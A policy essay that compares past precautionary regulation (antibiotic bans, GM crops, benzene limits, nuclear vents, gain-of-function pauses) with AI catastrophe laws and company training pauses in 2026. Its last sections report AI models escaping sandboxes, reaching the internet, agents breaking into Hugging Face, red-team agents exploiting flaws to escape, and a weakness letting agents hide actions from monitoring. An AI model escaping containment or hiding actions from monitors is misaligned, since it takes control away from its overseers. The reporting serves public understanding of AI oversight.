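Those counts also partly measure the benefit. Denmark banned the antibiotic growth promoter virginiamycin in January 1998, before the rest of the EU, and kept testing for resistance. In one common gut bacterium from chickens, the share of samples resistant to the drug fell from 66 percent in 1997 to 34 percent in 2000. A World Health Organization review estimated that ending the use of growth promoters cost about €1 a pig, or 1 percent of production costs, and found no net cost for poultry. Nobody has shown how many human infections the ban prevented, but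 the EU thought the results good enough to extend the ban to all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006.

Europe lost a trade dispute over its precautionary restrictions on genetically modified crops. From 1999 several governments blocked all new approvals, although no EU law required this. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the freeze had caused "undue delay". The panel also ruled against six countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when the scientific evidence is too thin for a risk assessment, but the EU's own committees had already assessed these crops and found no reason for a ban. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle is part of international law.

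The Council made a decision about virginiamycin and gave its reasons, while the governments that opposed modified crops mostly avoided making one. That difference seems to explain the two results better than the size of either risk does. An AI pause with no stated question to answer and no end date would be more like the crop freeze.

American growers put their lost maize sales at about $300 million a year. The loss to society was smaller, because European buyers got their grain elsewhere. The health benefit was probably close to zero, since a 2016 National Academies report found no solid evidence that approved genetically modified foods were less safe than conventional ones. The EU's defeat at the WTO changed little. The United States never carried out its threatened retaliation, and a 2015 EU law lets member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops on grounds other than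 safety.

### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

American courts have sometimes wanted regulators to quantify a risk before restricting it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came from workers exposed to much higher levels. OSHA reasoned that no level was known to be safe and did not estimate how many deaths the lower limit would prevent. It expected employers to spend $266 million on equipment, or roughly $1.3 billion in today's prices.

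The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit and show that the new one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes is. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

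OSHA then did the calculation and estimated that a working life at ten parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against ten at one part per million. In 1987 it adopted the same one-part-per-million limit it had chosen in 1978, and that limit still stands. The occupational health researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. At $10 million each, that is $300 million to $4.9 billion. This may be more than employers saved by spending the money nine years later, but the range is too wide to be sure.

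The ruling interpreted one workplace safety law, so it would bind an AI agency only if Congress used similar words. The agency would then be in a worse position than OSHA, which could estimate risk from records of exposed workers. The lowest survey estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which is above Stevens's one in a thousand. But a court might not accept an opinion survey as a finding of risk, and the agency would still have to show that its rule lowers the risk.

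### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had far better numbers than any AI regulator has, and used them to reject a precaution its own staff wanted. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, operators struggled to release pressure from the containment buildings, and any steam they released carried radioactive material. In November 2012, NRC staff compared two improvements for the 31 US reactors with similar containments. Vents that would still work during a meltdown would cost about $2 million a reactor, and vents with filters to catch most of the radioactive material about $15 million.

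Staff reported that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost of either option. They still recommended the filters because the probability of a meltdown was uncertain and filters would add another independent layer of protection. In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the cheaper vents and sent the filters for further study. In 2015 that study again found too little benefit, and the commissioners dropped the filter proposal.

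A rough calculation shows why the filters failed the cost-benefit test. If a reactor has a 2-in-100,000 chance of a meltdown each year and will run for another 25 years, its chance of a meltdown over that time is about 1 in 2,000. A $15 million filter would then break even only if it averted $30 billion of harm in a meltdown. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima at ¥13.5 trillion, about $120 billion, or $40 billion for each melted reactor. To break even, a filter would have to prevent three-quarters of that $40 billion. If the yearly chance of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000, it would have to prevent only 15 percent.

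Germany, France, Sweden and Switzerland, by contrast, had fitted filtered vents long before 2011, and Japan has required them at reactors of the Fukushima type since 2013. No filter has yet been used in a real meltdown, so nobody knows whether American plant owners were right to save money by not installing them.

The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost, and the agency weighs costs against benefits only for improvements beyond that level. Congress could set a similar floor for an AI agency. The agency would then have to decide what level of risk from an AI system counts as adequate protection, which is hard without an estimate of the probability of harm.

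### The pause on gain-of-function research

The closest precedent for a pause on AI research is the US funding pause on gain-of-function research in virology. Such research alters a germ so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new species, usually to learn how dangerous strains might evolve. In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them.

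Scientists disagreed widely about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic and would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths worldwide. At $10 million a life, the low end is an expected loss of $20 billion per laboratory per year. Fouchier, working from the precautions in his own laboratory, concluded that an infection would spread beyond it less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is less than one three-millionth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years.

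The government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to weigh the risks and benefits. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor to give firm probabilities, so Gryphon's 2016 report mostly compared each altered virus with natural strains that laboratories already handled. It found that most of the experiments added little risk, but that a few, such as those that made a dangerous virus spread more easily, could add a great deal. Because the report described the benefits in words, it gave no net benefit in dollars, but it helped officials separate a small group of worrying experiments from the rest.

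In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review, with officials judging whether the benefits of an experiment justified its risks. They reviewed only a handful of projects in the years that followed. The Covid-19 pandemic and the unresolved question of whether a laboratory accident started it then made the subject political. The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health issued instructions on suspending or ending such work (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

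The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bases the ban on "clear cases in which the potential benefits" do not outweigh the potential risks, a judgement about costs and benefits that it does not quantify. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), borderline projects can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and an independent review, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

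The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy because it bars experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Purely computational work remains legal in most cases, and he notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. Microbiologists quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* fear that the bans will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and would prefer to spend money on safer laboratories.

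Nobody can tell whether any of these policies reduced the risk. No known pandemic came from an American influenza laboratory before the 2014 pause or after it ended, which is consistent with both Lipsitch's estimate and Fouchier's. The harm to research is just as hard to measure, because it consists of discoveries that scientists didn't make. Officials revised the policy often, but after 2017 the changes followed a pandemic and changes of president more closely than any new estimate of the risk. An AI pause could easily have the same problems, since its supporters and opponents would disagree about probabilities at least as much.

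### How AI laws define a catastrophe

Legislators writing frontier AI laws have mostly avoided the dispute over how likely the harms are. They set a threshold for the size of harm, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and base legal duties on it.

| Measure | Status | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Covered only as crimes a model commits with little human oversight |
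| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Named: a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Amended before taking effect | 100 or more | $1 billion | Covered only as crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Much as in SB 53 |
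| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025 | No number | No number | Named as one of four risks |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Circulating in Congress | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Named: a model evading its developer's controls |

A harm threshold lets a legislature act without estimating a probability because it splits the expected-value calculation between lawmakers and developers. Lawmakers only have to agree on severity, for example that an event killing 50 people would be bad enough to justify some duty, which almost everyone accepts. Developers assess the likelihood. Under SB 53, each developer has to assess whether its models pose a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event, publish how it does so, and report serious incidents to the state. A mistake about the probability costs little if the duties are cheap to meet.

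The thresholds in these laws are conventions. The laws treat 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion in damage, although at $10 million per death the total would be $500 million, and they count a serious injury the same as a death. The thresholds are also low compared with the scenarios that worry people most. A loss of control that killed a million people would cause 20,000 times as many deaths as the casualty threshold.

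The anthrax letters had too few victims to meet the casualty threshold, and their cost exceeds $1 billion only on high estimates. The Tokyo subway attack would meet the casualty threshold once severe injuries were added to deaths. A $1 billion event would be a poor basis for the example rule, which costs $300 million a year and would have to prevent one such event every 40 months to break even. A threshold marks where a legal duty starts, so an assessment should not use it as the expected loss.

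SB 1047 went further than the laws that followed it. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against critical harms, keep the ability to shut a model down fully, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The expert group he asked for advice favoured transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting in its 2025 report. SB 53, which he signed that September, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It omits the shutdown requirement, which was the part of SB 1047 aimed most directly at loss of control.

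California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the best-known AI safety failure of the year. The law's purpose was disclosure, and it is too early to judge how well it has achieved that. New York's law has no record yet. The governor and legislators dropped its original threshold of 100 casualties when they brought the text close to California's, more because companies wanted one standard than because of any new evidence about harm.

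The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Instead of applying one harm threshold, each company sets its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, subject to the European Commission's supervision. This suits loss of control better than a threshold based on deaths, because a company can define a level by what a model can do before anybody is hurt. It also lets companies choose how strict to be. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, though the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

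### The draft federal bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill, according to a Reuters summary published by CNA (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's controls.

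The draft uses the same figures as California's SB 53, but to determine when the government may stop a company rather than what a company must write about. Because the risk must be "imminent", the draft also requires a judgment about probability, which thresholds usually avoid. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To halt the model, Commerce officials would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could step in.

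For a biological weapon, a judge could at least look at laboratory trials. For loss of control, there is no agreement on what evidence would show that a disaster was close, and by the time the evidence was clear, a judge's order might come too late. A company could fairly object that a government able to stop any model on a vague fear would also do a lot of damage.

The US government has already used export controls to halt AI models, which requires no impact assessment. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's account that export controls cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that the company restored it on 1 July. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have needed a judge's agreement for such a halt. Anthropic proposed this narrower power after the government had used an unexplained one against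 it, so it has both relevant experience and an obvious interest.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Charlie Bullock, the legal scholar who, with Christoph Winter, argued for building regulatory capacity first, wrote on X that Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. Congress has passed neither bill.

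The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, including parts of SB 53. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, had described the company as on the defensive over the draft, and the criticism may have had some effect.

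### Voluntary pauses

In 2023 Anthropic promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep.

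The 2026 pauses were all one company's decision about its own models.

| Company and period | What the company held back | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos model | Released |
| OpenAI, two weeks in August | Part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward | Resumed |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed without internet access |
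| Anthropic, November to January 2027 | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, of its next model | Still paused |

OpenAI's two training pauses each followed an incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources into safety work. The benefit was limited, because in September another model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says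 it repaired the flaws before it resumed training.

Finding and repairing real flaws is better evidence of reduced risk than any of the other AI measures can offer. OpenAI may not have needed to stop training to find them, since a company can test its defences at any time, although a pause frees staff and removes the pressure to keep going. Outsiders have confirmed only part of the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to KTVU's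 *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's pause is different because no incident prompted it. In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable.

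UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff following, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, so the next model will be delayed by somewhat less than six weeks.

Nobody has published the cost of the delay. At the $10 million a week assumed for the example rule, six weeks would cost $60 million, but the cost for a leading company's next model could be many times higher. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence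 of how investors valued the delay.

The blog's stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did move the date, but this doesn't show that the model will be safer when training starts.

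Critics also disagree about whether a short delay is any use. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. They disagree partly about how long it takes to learn to control such systems, which a six-week delay can't settle.

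Both men think one company slowing alone is not enough. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. He also wants it to require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside each company. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Neither proposal has become a bill. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January 2027, and Amodei says the company will extend it if the security work is not far enough along by then.
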